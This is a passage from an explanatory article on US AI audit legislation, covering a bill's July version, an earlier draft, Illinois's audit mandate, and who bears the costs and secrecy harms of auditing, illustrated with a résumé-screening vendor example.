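In the July version, the framework would also have to meet minimum requirements under the bill, so the auditor would have more to check than the company's own promises. According to the summary from Rep. Trahan's office, a federal official could raise the thresholds for computing power, revenue and spending, which would exempt some smaller developers from these duties. *Congress moves at tech pace* reports that the July version would override state law on three functions, but states could still regulate how companies deploy AI.

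An earlier bipartisan draft would have required audits by federally licensed organisations and imposed penalties of $1 million per violation. According to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*, parts of the industry objected to the audits and the data sharing. Bloomberg Government's *AI Transparency Requirements Emerge as Congress Crafts Framework* quotes Credo AI, a start-up that helps businesses adopt AI responsibly, in support of federal transparency rules. New rules could bring the company customers.

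The FRONTIER Act's audits concern catastrophic risks, so they would not reach the résumé tool's vendor or its client.

### Disputes about facts and disputes about who pays

Better evidence could settle some of these disagreements. Illinois's audit duty, which begins in 2028, will show whether a mandate produces competent auditors, especially if a second team repeats a few of the audits. Researchers could test whether the market rewards audited companies by comparing their sales before and after an audit. They could also check whether companies' fears about trade secrets are realistic by counting how often auditors have leaked them.

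Even if everyone accepted the same figures, other disagreements would remain, including who should pay for an audit and whether it is fair to go without one. Suppose the résumé vendor has 100 clients with 380 applicants each, and an audit costs $100,000 a year, or about $2.60 per applicant. The vendor could accept lower profits or charge its clients more, or a government could pay with taxes. If nobody pays, there is no audit, and applicants whom a faulty tool wrongly rejects bear the loss.

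The FRONTIER Act's thresholds raise the same question. A developer that spends $1 billion over three years spends about $333 million a year, so a $1 million yearly audit at AAL-2 would add 0.3%, which few people could call a crushing burden. The burden may be real for a small vendor, and an exemption would remove it, but an applicant loses just as much when a small vendor's tool makes the mistake.

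Secrecy also shifts harm from one party to another. A developer that must publish a valuable method loses an advantage to its rivals. A developer that may keep its error rates secret avoids embarrassment and lawsuits, but the people it scores lose evidence they might need in court. Confidential audits reduce the harm to the developer but only part of the harm to the people scored, because a rejected applicant cannot use a report that stays with the board.
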